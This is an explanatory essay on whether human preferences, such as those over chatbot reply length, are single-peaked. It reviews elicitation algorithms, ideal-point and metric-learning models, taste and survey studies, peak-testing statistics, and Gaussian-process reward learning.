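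A different problem is that the peak search can make many errors when preferences are only nearly single-peaked. In Conitzer's example, a voter ranks eight candidates from left to right, except that the voter puts the fifth, a friend, ahead of the fourth. The peak search first compares the fourth candidate with the fifth, and because the friend wins, it never considers the first three as possible peaks. It ends with the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which gets 9 of the 28 pairs wrong, while the plain left-to-right ranking gets only one wrong. Repeatedly removing the loser of the two end candidates gives the left-to-right ranking here, because it compares the friend with the first candidate and not with the fourth. A wrong answer due to noise would cause the same kind of error in the peak search.

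A developer can check a ranking by asking about each pair of neighbours in it, which takes n − 1 more comparisons. If an answer contradicts the ranking, the developer has to sort the options without assuming a peak. The average number of comparisons stays low if few people fail the check. But a developer who isn't sure that preferences are single-peaked has to check everyone, and with 1,000 options, the 999 extra questions per person eliminate the advantage of knowing exact positions.

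Some sets of options don't fit on a line but do fit on a tree. For example, a plain reply might be at the centre, with separate branches for adding examples, citations or jokes. Dey and Misra (2018), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, require a person's preferences to be single-peaked along every path through the tree. The number of comparisons per person grows in proportion to n log ℓ, where ℓ is the number of branch ends. In the extreme case, every option except the central one is its own branch. The assumption then requires only that the central option comes first or second, with the others in any order, so it hardly reduces the number of comparisons. Most of the reduction remains if removing a few options would turn the tree into a line.

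### Ideal points with several features

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950. With several features, each option is a list of numbers x, and the person has an ideal point u, which is the combination of values they would like best. They prefer x to y if x is closer to u:

|x − u|² < |y − u|².

Expanding both sides gives |x|² − 2x·u + |u|² < |y|² − 2y·u + |u|². The term |u|² cancels, which leaves

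2(x − y)·u > |x|² − |y|².

The options are known, so this is a linear condition on u. Its boundary is the plane (a line if there are two features) that bisects the segment from x to y at right angles. From each choice, the developer learns which side of such a plane the ideal point is on, and many choices confine it to a small region.

Suppose one feature is length, on a scale where each quadrupling adds 1, so that 50, 200 and 800 words become 0, 1 and 2. The other is the number of worked examples. If a person prefers 200 words without examples, (1, 0), to 800 words with two examples, (2, 2), the condition becomes u₁ + 2u₂ < 3.5. This rules out an ideal of 200 words with two examples, for which the left side is 5. An ideal of 800 words without examples remains possible, because the left side is 2.

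The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of features but stays far below the number without restrictions. Sixteen options form 120 pairs, and with two features, the 120 corresponding lines divide a plane into at most 7,261 regions, each with its own ranking. If each answer halved the remaining possibilities, 13 answers could distinguish that many rankings, compared with 7 for one feature and 45 without restrictions.

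To allow for noise, a developer can set the score to s(x) = −c|x − u|² and use the Bradley-Terry model. The score gap is then

s(x) − s(y) = 2c(x − y)·u − c(|x|² − |y|²).

The unknowns c and cu enter this formula linearly, so fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression with one more feature, |x|², than a linear score. As c approaches zero while cu stays fixed, the ideal point moves off to infinity and the score becomes linear. If the fitted c is negative, the score is lowest at the fitted point instead of highest, which suggests that the ideal-point assumption is wrong for this person.

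### Learning the distance too

Ordinary distance treats one unit of every feature as equally important, so the choice of units affects the conclusions. If the developer had measured length in doublings, the options above would be (2, 0) and (4, 2), and an ideal of 200 words with two examples would be equally far from both, so the same choice would no longer rule that ideal out. Ordinary distance also ignores interactions between features. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shopper whose preferred shoe material changes when the price goes from $50 to $200.

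To fix this, they learn the distance from the same choices. They replace |x − u|² with the squared Mahalanobis distance (x − u)ᵀM(x − u), where M is a symmetric matrix. Its diagonal entries weight the individual features, and the others describe how pairs of features interact. The score still has a single peak at u. With two features, however, the best value of the first is u₁ − (M₁₂/M₁₁)(x₂ − u₂), so it shifts as the second feature changes unless M₁₂ is zero.

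With v = −2Mu, the difference between two squared distances is linear in M and v together. For d features, the distance has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and the ideal point has d. A developer would therefore need at least d(d + 1)/2 + d answers even if each one gave the exact difference in squared distance. Real answers show only which option is closer.

| Features | Distance known | One weight per feature | Full distance, one person | Full distance shared by 1,000 people, per person |
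|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 5,150 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 501,500 | 1,501 |

The last column covers the case where people have different ideal points but judge similarity in the same way, so everyone's answers help estimate a single M. *One for All* (2022) extended the method to this case and gave the first guarantees for it. PAL, a reward model for people with different tastes, also uses ideal points.

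In simulations with 100 items and up to ten features, Xu and Davenport's estimates of the ideal point and the distance were poor after 10 comparisons and close to the truth after 500. The simulated people made no mistakes. With two features, learning the distance gave better rankings than assuming ordinary distance when that assumption was false, and only slightly worse rankings when it was true.

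Five hundred questions are a lot for one person, and even the shared version needs more answers per person than there are features. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that adding more people can't, in general, make up for fewer answers from each. If each person gives d or fewer answers, one can learn nothing about M, even with infinitely many people and answers that give exact differences in distance. Each new person adds an ideal point with d unknown coordinates, so for any wrong M, one can choose ideal points that reproduce everyone's answers.

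The exception is when many options lie on lines or other low-dimensional slices of the feature space. On a single line, a person behaves as if their ideal point were on that line, so the only unknowns are the position of that point and the weight of distance along the line. Wang and colleagues estimate the distance on each slice and then combine the results. With ten features, they need at least 55 lines. In simulations with 80 lines and noisy answers, two comparisons per person were enough to recover M well if enough people answered for each line. The method also worked when options were slightly off the lines, but the estimates could fail as the deviations grew.

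For a chatbot, this suggests asking people about replies that differ in one controlled respect, such as several lengths of the same answer. Ordinary pairs of replies differ in many respects at once, and the result for options in general position suggests that we would learn little about the distance from a handful of these ordinary comparisons per person.

### A fitted peak that may not be real

Xu and Davenport also applied their method to admissions to a PhD program at Georgia Tech. They took 33 applicants who received fellowships, 33 who were admitted without one and 34 who were rejected. They treated every applicant in a higher group as preferred to every applicant in a lower one, which gave 3,333 comparisons. They expected the ideal applicant to have the highest possible value of every feature, but the fitted ideal had 162.5 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 158 on the verbal part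 (both scored from 130 to 170), 4.68 out of 6 for writing, and 15.3 out of about 20 for recommendation letters. Only the grade average, 4.06 on a four-point scale, was above its maximum.

The committee probably didn't think less of applicants for scoring 170. Xu and Davenport point out that it considered much that was missing from the data, and that many rejected applicants had higher test scores than some fellowship holders. If applicants with top scores tended to be weaker in some unrecorded respect, the model would attribute that weakness to the scores. So a peak inside the range of a feature doesn't show that anyone prefers moderate values of it. The same could happen with reply length if the longest replies in a dataset also contained the most errors.

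The model can still predict well when its peak is spurious, as long as the missing features keep the same relationship to the recorded ones. A system trained to raise the score can break that relationship, for example by shortening a long reply that contained no errors.

### Learning whether a feature has a peak

A developer may not know whether more of a feature is better, worse, or good only up to a point. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to infer from data which of four shapes the preference for a feature has: rising, falling, single-peaked, or single-valleyed (worst somewhere in the middle). The method learns from options that someone has already placed in categories, such as "good" or "bad", rather than from pairwise choices.

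In their model, each criterion has a set of approved values and a weight. An option is good if it has approved values on criteria whose weights add up to at least a threshold. The approved values are everything above a limit for a rising criterion, everything below a limit for a falling one, everything inside an interval for a single-peaked one, and everything outside an interval for a single-valleyed one. The fitting program searches for the shapes, limits, weights and threshold that classify the most examples correctly. It needs to represent only intervals and their complements, because an approved interval that extends past the lowest value in the data is equivalent to a falling criterion, and one that extends past the highest value is equivalent to a rising one.

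In simulations with 200 examples and four to nine criteria, the fitted models classified about 93% of new options correctly. They were much worse at identifying the shapes. With nine criteria, they found the correct shape 55% of the time when one was unknown and 35% when four were, while guessing would give 25%. When only one shape was unknown, the program identified it in 78% of cases if the criterion had a high weight, but in 44% if it had a low one. These figures cover only runs that finished within an hour. With nine criteria and four unknown shapes, only 28 of 100 runs did, so performance across all runs could be worse.

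High accuracy on new options is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right shape. A wrong shape for a minor criterion rarely changes which category an option falls into, but it could matter a lot when a system pushes that criterion to an extreme.

Minoungou and colleagues also used records of 898 patients whom doctors had graded by fitness for surgery. Blood glucose should be single-peaked, because both low and high levels are unhealthy. With all the patients included, the model classified 99.4% correctly but treated lower glucose as better, approving every level below 1.18 grams per litre. It still treated lower glucose as better after the researchers removed 97 patients with normal glucose who were in the less healthy group. The model produced a peak, with an approved interval from 0.93 to 1.18, only after they also removed the patients with low glucose who were in the healthier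 group.

The second removal took out the patients whose grades contradicted a peak. The test therefore shows that the method can represent a peak when the data contain one, but not that it can discover one in ordinary records. The doctors' grades depended on much besides glucose, and a falling criterion may have described the full data better.

A quadratic score gives a similar test for pairwise choices. If its turning point lies within the range of the data, the feature is single-peaked when the score curves downwards and single-valleyed when it curves upwards. If the turning point lies outside that range, the score is monotone over the observed values.

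### Turning a peak into a monotone feature

Minoungou and colleagues handle an approved interval by recoding each value of the criterion as its distance from the middle of the interval. A value is approved if this distance is at most half the interval's width, so lower values of the recoded criterion are better. The same recoding also works for scores. If a person likes replies less the further their length is from 252 words on a logarithmic scale, the person's score is single-peaked in length but monotone in |log(words/252)|.

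Distance from the peak is not enough if the person minds short replies more than long ones. This can be solved with two features, the shortfall below the peak and the excess above it, each equal to zero on the other side. A single-peaked score never rises as either feature grows, so it is monotone in both. In the reply-length example, with an assumed peak at 200 words, a penalty of 2 for each factor of four below the peak and 1 for each factor of four above it reproduces the true scores of 0, 2 and 1 exactly.

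So the claim that monotone rewards are enough has no definite meaning until someone specifies the features. A developer who knows the best length can recode length as distance from it and use any of the monotone models. But a wrong value for the peak can make the model rank lengths incorrectly again. If the developer measures distance from 400 words on the logarithmic scale, 200 and 800 words are equally far away, so the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either, although the person chooses 200 words 73% of the time. An assumed peak above 400 makes the model rank 800 words above 200, and one below 200 makes it rank 50 words above 800. The model ranks these lengths correctly only if the assumed peak is between 200 and 400 words.

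### Fitting the reply-length example

The alternative is to estimate the peak from the choices. Let t be the number of quadruplings from 50 words, so that t is 0, 1 and 2 for the three lengths. The quadratic score

s(t) = 3.5t − 1.5t²

gives 0, 2 and 1. It matches all three choice probabilities and reaches 78% accuracy, the most that the noise allows, where the log-linear score reached 63% and the best monotone curve 70%. Its peak is at t = 3.5/3, which is about 252 words.

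The perfect fit is not evidence for the quadratic, because the quadratic has two adjustable parameters and three scores have only two independent gaps. Other single-peaked curves fit just as well but peak elsewhere.

| Score that matches all three probabilities | Best length | Predicted chance that it beats 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in log length | 252 words | 0.51 |
| Tent in log length with equal slopes | 283 words | 0.62 |
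| 2.16 × log(words) − words/150 | 325 words | 0.55 |
| Quadratic in word count | 458 words | 0.79 |

A tent function with unequal slopes can fit the same probabilities with its peak at any length between 50 and 800 words. The choices imply only that the peak is somewhere in that range. The figure of 252 words comes from using a quadratic in log length.

Error bars would not reveal this. With 100 answers for each pair, the usual 95% interval for the quadratic's peak would run from about 229 to 277 words, which excludes the other three peaks in the table. The interval accounts for noise in the answers but not for error in the assumed shape of the curve.

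A developer choosing a length from these data has good reason to stay with 200 words. The quadratic predicts a gain of only 0.04 from moving to 252. If the person's score is single-peaked but drops sharply just after 200, the move could lower it by up to 1 point. A system trained to raise the fitted score would still move to 252.

### Symmetry and the choice of questions

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the symmetry of the quadratic, which gives equal rewards at equal distances on either side of the peak. Which distances are equal depends on the scale. If the person's preferences are symmetric in log length, preferring 800 words to 50 puts the peak above 200, their midpoint on that scale, and preferring 200 to 800 puts it below 400. If the preferences are symmetric in word count, the same two choices put the peak between 425 and 500. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice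 of scale alone determines whether the estimated peak is closer to 300 words or 460.

Real preferences may not be symmetric on any natural scale. Conitzer describes a voter who wants a budget to be as large as possible up to 500 but prefers a budget of 0 to one of 501, perhaps because the extra money would come from another project. This preference is single-peaked, with its peak at 500. But a midpoint search that used the voter's choice between 0 and 501 would place their ideal below 250.5.

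Symmetry also affects which questions are worth asking. For a quadratic score −c(x − p)², the gap between a higher value y and a lower value x is

s(y) − s(x) = 2c(y − x)(p − m),

where m is the midpoint between x and y. Pairs with the same midpoint all test whether the peak is above or below it, but wider pairs give clearer answers. Under the quadratic in log length, a person picks 800 words over 50 with probability 0.73, 400 over 100 with probability 0.62, and 222 over 180 with probability 0.52. All three pairs test whether the peak is above 200 words. Taking the majority of 11 answers to the first question gives the right result about 95% of the time, while the third needs about 1,900 answers for the same reliability.

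Without symmetry, choosing 800 words over 50 implies only that the peak is above 50, so the wide pair is nearly useless for locating it. In general, when a person prefers the longer of two replies, the peak must be above the shorter reply's length, and when they prefer the shorter, it must be below the longer reply's length. Narrow pairs in the middle of the range therefore give the tightest limits, but people find these pairs the hardest to tell apart. Assuming symmetry can save a developer many questions, but interpreting the answers to the questions that save the most depends on that assumption.

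A sensible compromise is to ask about pairs for which the competing curves predict different answers. Given a 252-word reply and a 458-word reply, the quadratic in log length predicts that the person picks the shorter one 57% of the time, and the quadratic in word count predicts 30%. About 36 answers about this pair would distinguish the two curves with an error rate of around 5%, whereas any number of additional comparisons among replies of 50, 200 and 800 words could not distinguish them.

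## Whether people's preferences have one peak or several

A developer who fits a single-peaked score assumes that people's preferences have one peak. Conitzer, whose procedures depend on that assumption, wrote that he knew of no empirical study of how often it holds for voters. The best evidence would be one person's ratings of how much they like many levels of a single feature, with everything else fixed. Taste researchers have collected almost exactly this kind of data using sugar water.

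### How much sugar people like

Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, gave 148 adults aged 18 to 34 plain water and seven sugar solutions, each twice and in random order. The solutions ranged from about 11 grams of sugar per litre to about 342 (1 mole per litre, or 1 M). Participants swirled each sample for ten seconds, spat it out and rated it from −50 (dislike extremely) to +50 (like extremely).

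A clustering program then grouped people whose ratings followed similar curves. Three groups contained 92% of the participants. The researchers used a simple rule to sort all but two of the rest into these groups, leaving out two people with erratic ratings. Of those sorted, 46 people (31.5%) liked the solutions more as they got sweeter, 27 (18.5%) liked them less, and 73 (50%) belonged to a group whose liking peaked at 0.25 M.

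Taken at face value, this means that a monotone score suits half of these people and a single-peaked score suits all of them, since rising and falling scores are special cases of single-peaked ones. Differences in perception don't seem to explain why the groups differ, because all three rated the stronger solutions as sweeter.

The peaks are shallow, though. On a 100-point scale, the main peaked group gave average ratings of 1.0 to the weakest sugar solution, 8.9 to the 0.25 M solution and −1.5 to the strongest. Participants tasted each solution only twice, so a peak that small is hard to detect in one person's ratings, and some members of the group may have been close to indifferent throughout. Under the rule for the leftover participants, anyone who rated the 1 M solution between −15 and +15 was classed as peaked, which would include a person who doesn't care about sweetness at all.

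The rising group is also less uniform than its name suggests, since 22 of its 46 members did not give the 1 M solution their highest rating. Those 22 rated it 25.3 on average, and the 0.67 M solution 30.6. Their liking may really peak near the top of the range, but a plateau explains these ratings about as well. If a person's liking levels off, noise alone will sometimes give a weaker solution the highest rating, and a group selected for this will show a dip at 1 M on average.

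None of the three main groups had two peaks, but people with two peaks would not form a cluster if the peaks' locations differed from person to person, so the clustering could have missed them. An older classification that Iatridi and colleagues describe has a separate type for people whose liking changes unsystematically, and noisy ratings would make it hard to tell whether such a person has several peaks or none.

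*Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* found the same three patterns in 126 adults in the United States, and the peaked group liked 0.5 M best. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2024) reported similar proportions in two larger British samples in *Comparing body composition between the sweet-liking phenotypes*.

| Sample | Solutions used to sort people | Rising | Middle group | Falling |
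|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iatridi and colleagues, 146 people | 7, plus water | 31.5% | 50% | 18.5% |
| Armitage and colleagues, first experiment, 200 people | 1 | 35.5% | 46.5% | 18% |
| Armitage and colleagues, second experiment, 314 people | 1 | 30.6% | 48.7% | 20.7% |

But the larger samples don't confirm the shapes. The researchers sorted people by two ratings of the 1 M solution and assumed that a middling rating meant a peak at some lower concentration. They excluded 37 of 286 people in the first experiment and 22 of 338 in the second for liking the solution once and disliking it once, with ratings more than 30 points apart. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 1,435 twins, used a single rating of a single solution. The evidence that individuals have peaks therefore comes mostly from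 the smaller studies that tested many concentrations.

The result may not carry over to other features, or even to other tastes. In *The Effects of Acute Sleep Curtailment on Salt Taste Measures*, both people who liked salty water and people who disliked it rated it lower as the salt concentration rose.

### Averages can hide peaks or create them

Studies that report only group averages are much harder to interpret. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* sorted 100 people into 28 "likers" and 72 "dislikers" by how they rated the strongest of five solutions. The last row of the table weights the two groups by size.

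| Average liking at | 0.05 M | 0.10 M | 0.21 M | 0.42 M | 0.83 M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 likers | −7.6 | −5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| 72 dislikers | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | −16.4 |
| All 100 people | 3.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The average rating is highest at 0.21 M. But the likers' ratings rise all the way to the strongest solution, so a system that served everyone 0.21 M would give likers a drink they rate 12 instead of one they rate 51. The dislikers' average curve also has a peak, but it probably combines people whose liking peaks with people whose liking only falls. Iatridi and colleagues criticise sorting people into two groups for this reason.

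Average scores can even peak at a middle length when no individual's scores do. Suppose one person scores replies of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words at 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.8, and another scores them at 3.8, 3.5, 3, 2 and 0. Both preferences are monotone, since the first person always prefers a longer reply and the second a shorter one. Their average scores are 1.9, 2.75, 3, 2.75 and 1.9, which peak at 200 words.

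Averaging two people's scores can also produce two peaks when each person has only one. Suppose the first person scores five lengths 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the second scores them 0, 0, 1, 3 and 1. The first person's scores peak at 100 words and the second's at 400. The averages are 0.5, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which peak at both 100 and 400 words and dip at 200.

### Agreeing with statements about oneself

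Psychologists who design questionnaires have long had a version of the same dispute. In the approach that Rensis Likert introduced in 1932, the probability of agreeing with a statement rises with the trait it measures. For example, more sociable people are more likely to agree with "I enjoy parties". Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 Years After Likert*, call this a dominance process and argue that methods based on it are misguided. They prefer methods that go back to Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, in which people agree with statements close to their own position. For example, very sociable people might reject "I enjoy parties if they end early" because they want to stay late, and very unsociable people might reject it because they don't enjoy parties at all, so agreement would be highest in the middle.

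In *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues fitted two dominance models and two ideal-point models to answers from a standard personality test, the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire. The ideal-point models fitted as well or better. Stark and colleagues say this is because ideal-point models can represent a rising curve but don't require one.

A model that includes monotone curves as a special case will usually fit at least as well as a model restricted to them, even if most of the true curves are monotone. The result therefore supports using a model that can find a peak if there is one, but it doesn't show that peaks are common. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares responded to the article by Drasgow and colleagues in a published commentary, *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*.

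The more important limitation for reward models is that these curves describe differences between people. Each person typically responds to a statement once, and the curve shows how agreement varies from unsociable people to sociable ones, so it doesn't show how much one person likes different levels of a feature. A person who agrees that they like short parties is also describing themselves, rather than choosing between a two-hour party and a six-hour one.

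### When people reject the middle

The clearest evidence of preferences with more than one peak comes from politics. In *"Do Something" Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* (2014), the political scientist Patrick Egan used specially designed national surveys to study problems that Americans thought current policy was handling badly. Many respondents ranked the moderate status quo below both a liberal and a conservative alternative, so their preferences dip in the middle of the usual left-right axis.

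*Facility location with double-peaked preference* (2015) recounts one of Egan's historical examples, a survey from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War. Respondents considered pulling out entirely, keeping troops in Vietnam while trying to end the war, and taking a stronger stand. A considerable fraction ranked the middle option, which was the policy at the time, below both others.

Here each respondent compares several options, so the dip doesn't come from averaging doves and hawks. But the middle option was also the existing policy in these cases. People may have rejected it because it was failing, not because it was moderate, and might have welcomed a new policy that was equally moderate. Egan's own explanation also suggests this. He finds that people want the government to "do something", that double peaks are less common on issues where people disagree about the goal, and that they become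 more common when outside events make the problem seem more serious.

Election data give less information about individuals. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) tested whether the voters in real elections fit a common axis and, if not, measured how many candidates or voters one would have to remove to make them fit. The researchers describe the single-peaked elections they found as degenerate, meaning that these elections cover only a small part of what single-peakedness allows. Voters in an election that fails the test may still have one peak each, because they may order the candidates along different axes.

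The same caution applies to a study of how discussion affects preferences. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared participants' preferences before and after Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of citizens learns about an issue and discusses it. They found that the group came closer to single-peakedness, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. According to List and colleagues, growing agreement about what to do did not fully explain this shift.

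Any one ranking is single-peaked on some axis, so the change was in how well people's rankings fit a shared axis. The result suggests that an axis that fits considered judgements may fit quick ones less well, perhaps most of all on unfamiliar subjects. Most comparisons of chatbot replies are probably closer to quick judgements.

### Where a second peak comes from

Preferences can have a second peak when a middle option serves neither of two purposes. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025) gives the example of parents who might want either high spending on public schools, so that their children can attend them, or low spending, so that they pay less tax and can use private schools. Moderate spending gives them a mediocre public school and a substantial tax bill.

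To see how this works, suppose a public budget of x costs a family x in tax. A public school with that budget is worth 1.5x to them, and a private school is worth 8 after fees, whatever the budget. The family will choose the better school once it knows the budget, so its score is

s(x) = max(8, 1.5x) − x.

If x can be anything from 0 to 10, the score falls from 8 at no spending to about 2.7 at x = 5.3, then rises to 5 at x = 10. A family committed to a private school would always prefer less spending, and one committed to a public school would always prefer more, so the dip appears only because this family can choose between them. In general, when people pick the best use for an option after they see it, their score is the highest of several curves, which can have several peaks even if each curve has only one.

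Preferences over the length of a chatbot's replies could also have two peaks. A person might want either two sentences to act on or a full explanation to learn from. A medium-length reply may be too long for the first purpose and too short for the second. If the prompt makes the purpose clear, one peak for each purpose is enough.

A second peak can also appear when an unrecorded feature changes along with the recorded one. Suppose a person's scores for plain replies of 50, 200, 400 and 800 words are 0, 2, 1.5 and 1, and a worked example adds 1.5. If only the 800-word replies in the dataset contain a worked example, the scores become 0, 2, 1.5 and 2.5. A developer who records only word counts will find two peaks, at 200 and 800 words. A system trained on these scores might write 800 words without an example, which the person likes less than a plain 200-word reply.

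Food studies show how difficult it is to change only one feature. *Consumer heterogeneity in sweet-sour preferences* had 168 volunteers taste five mixtures of sweet and sour. Of these, 61 preferred the sweeter mixtures, 46 preferred the sourer ones, 41 had a peak in between and 20 had a fairly flat pattern. In the first group, liking correlated 0.49 with perceived sweetness and −0.75 with perceived sourness, so these people may have been avoiding sourness more than seeking sweetness. *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* gave 1,208 people chocolate pudding with increasing amounts of sugar and also found a group with a peak. But sugar suppresses bitterness as well as adding sweetness, so each step changed at least two things that people care about.

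Egan's explanation also involves a second feature, how much the government does. If people want more action and don't mind which kind, their preference is monotone in distance from the status quo, even though it dips on the left-right axis. Recoding each position as that distance would remove the dip, just as recoding reply length as distance from the best length removes a peak.

### Three options are too few to locate the peaks

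A ranking of left, middle and right can show that someone likes the middle least. It can't show where their preferences peak. Put the status quo at 0, the liberal alternative at −1 and the conservative alternative at 1, and consider two people with these scores:

s₁(x) = |x| and s₂(x) = 2|x| − x².

Both people give the alternatives a score of 1 and the status quo a score of 0, so they would give the same answers in any survey restricted to these three options. But the first person's preferences form a valley, so they keep liking policies more as the policies get more extreme. The second person's preferences peak at −1 and 1. At −2 and 2, the first person's score is 2 and the second person's is back to 0.

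Both people count as multi-peaked, but the difference between them matters a lot if a system optimises the fitted score. A system that learns a valley will choose one of the extremes, which the second person likes no better than the status quo. Confirming that someone has two peaks inside the range requires at least five levels, with the second and fourth each better than both of their neighbours.

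### Reply length

The evidence about AI outputs is mostly about length, and much of it consists of averages. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest bias toward longer replies, with chosen replies slightly longer than rejected ones, and only a limited influence of length alone on preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning replies to clinical questions were systematically longer than losing ones, though not reliably safer.

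Such averages can't show whether liking keeps rising, levels off or reverses. In the reply-length example, if all three pairs of lengths are equally common in the data, the replies the person chooses are on average 61 words longer than the ones they reject. A developer who looked only at this average would conclude that the person prefers longer replies, yet they choose 200 words over 800 nearly three times out of four.

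Some studies estimate a slope and not just a difference, but a slope has the same problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how language models rank medical answers. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with an improvement of 1.3 places for single answers and up to 3 places for conversations. A constant change per doubling is a straight line in the logarithm of length, so it can't show a peak. The judges were also models, not people, and if developers use such judges to produce training data, the resulting preference for length may be stronger than any that people have.

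*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries to remove the effect of length from reward models, but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero. The researchers point out that people often favor more detailed replies, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. Length can matter to people even if the correlation is exactly zero. If replies of 50, 200 and 800 words score 0, 2 and 0 for someone, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of length is zero, although that person strongly prefers 200 words.

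The closest thing to a peak comes from an experiment that measured people's accuracy rather than their preferences. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether AI answers of three lengths were correct. When the answer was wrong, the estimated probability that a participant noticed was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. People may still prefer the longer answers that mislead them. The estimates also describe the participants as a group, so they don't establish that any one person does best at medium length.

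A developer who wants to know whether longer replies eventually become less liked would do better to copy the sugar studies, showing the same person five or more versions of a reply, from very short to very long, and repeating each comparison to estimate the noise. But longer versions normally contain more information. If the writer pads a short reply with empty sentences, liking will probably peak very early, whereas with useful detail the peak may come much later or not at all. Either result would be correct for the replies tested, but it wouldn't show the effect of word count alone.

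### Testing for a peak

Researchers who suspect a peak usually fit a quadratic and test whether its curvature is statistically significant. Simonsohn's *Two-lines* (2017) argues that this doesn't work, because a curve can bend without ever turning down. His later paper *Two Lines* (2018) reports that the quadratic test's false-positive rate can reach 100% in some scenarios, and gives the logarithm as an example of a curve that it wrongly classifies as having a peak.

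This is easy to reproduce with reply lengths. Suppose replies of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every doubling adds a point and longer is always better. The least-squares quadratic in word count peaks at about 712 words. That is within the range of the data, so even a developer who checks where the curve peaks would conclude that replies can be too long. More data would make this false conclusion look more certain. In a later post, Simonsohn raised the same objection to a published claim about how creativity varies with the amount of AI involvement.

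His alternative is to fit one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. If the first line rises and the second falls, that is evidence of a peak. In the example above, with the break at 200 words, both lines rise, so the test correctly finds no peak.

The result depends on where the break is. If the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2.5, the peak is at 400 words, but with a break at 200, the line through the scores at 200, 400 and 800 words still rises slightly. A break at 400 would reveal the peak. The test also can't distinguish one peak from several. The earlier average of 0.5, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5 has two peaks and a dip at 200 words, but the test gives a rising line up to 200 and a falling line after it. A more flexible curve, such as a spline with several joints, would show the dip if there were enough data.

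Pairwise comparisons allow a more direct test, without fitting a curve. If a person reliably prefers a medium reply to both a shorter and a longer one, their score can't be monotone over that range. In the reply-length example, 100 answers about 200 versus 800 words would favor 200 about 73 times. If the person were indifferent, a preference for 200 that strong would appear less than once in 100,000 such experiments. Together with the even clearer preference for 200 words over 50, this is strong evidence of a peak between 50 and 800. If the person instead reliably prefers both the shorter and the longer reply to the medium one, their score can't be single-peaked.

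*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) tests whether a person's answers to several survey questions, taken together, fit a single ideal. Each respondent answers the same questions repeatedly, each time under a different linear constraint that rules out some combinations of answers. If the person has one ideal combination and likes others less the farther they are from it, each choice limits where that ideal can be. If no ideal satisfies all of these limits, the single-peaked model is wrong for that respondent. A single unconstrained choice could not show this, because the chosen combination could always be the person's ideal.

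## Rewards with no assumed shape, and the cost of assuming a wrong one

If a person's preferences may have two peaks, a developer can stop assuming a shape and let the comparisons determine it. But the developer then needs another assumption to link the scores of different lengths. *Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (2025) makes the general point that no useful optimisation algorithm can exist for a function with no regularity. The usual assumptions are that the score is smooth, that only a few features matter, or that a network trained on other data already computes the right features.

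### Splines and Gaussian processes

The smallest change is to keep the additive model, which has a straight piece for each interval of a feature's range, but let the pieces fall as well as rise. With enough intervals, such a curve can approximate any non-linear value function, as *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting* (2019) notes. A dip at 200 words needs only two pieces, one falling from 50 to 200 and one rising from 200 to 800. The slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet, so some researchers use cubic splines, whose slope and curvature are continuous. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) fits curves made of polynomial pieces to comparisons between neighbours in a ranking.

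A Gaussian process needs no intervals. It treats the scores of all options as jointly normal random variables and assumes that similar options have correlated scores. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for robots in which the correlation between the scores of options x and y is exp(−θ|x − y|²), apart from a term that fixes one option's score at zero. If θ = 1 and length is measured in quadruplings, the scores of 50-word and 200-word replies have a correlation of 0.37, and those of 50-word and 800-word replies have a correlation of 0.02. Each choice raises the probability of the score functions that predicted it. The model then gives an estimated score and an uncertainty for every option, and the estimate can have as many peaks as the data support.

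The program also uses this uncertainty to choose questions. It looks for a pair where it can't yet predict the answer, but where a person with any one of the plausible score functions would find the choice easy. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on simulated people in a driving task and a throwing task. A linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, though the Gaussian process could match it within the 200 questions they allowed. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely between simulated people.

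The method suits problems with few features, because the computation becomes heavy as features are added. In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) explains that he didn't use a larger formula because his approach keeps a probability distribution over all the parameters, which is hard to learn from comparisons when there are many parameters.

### Learned features and pretrained networks

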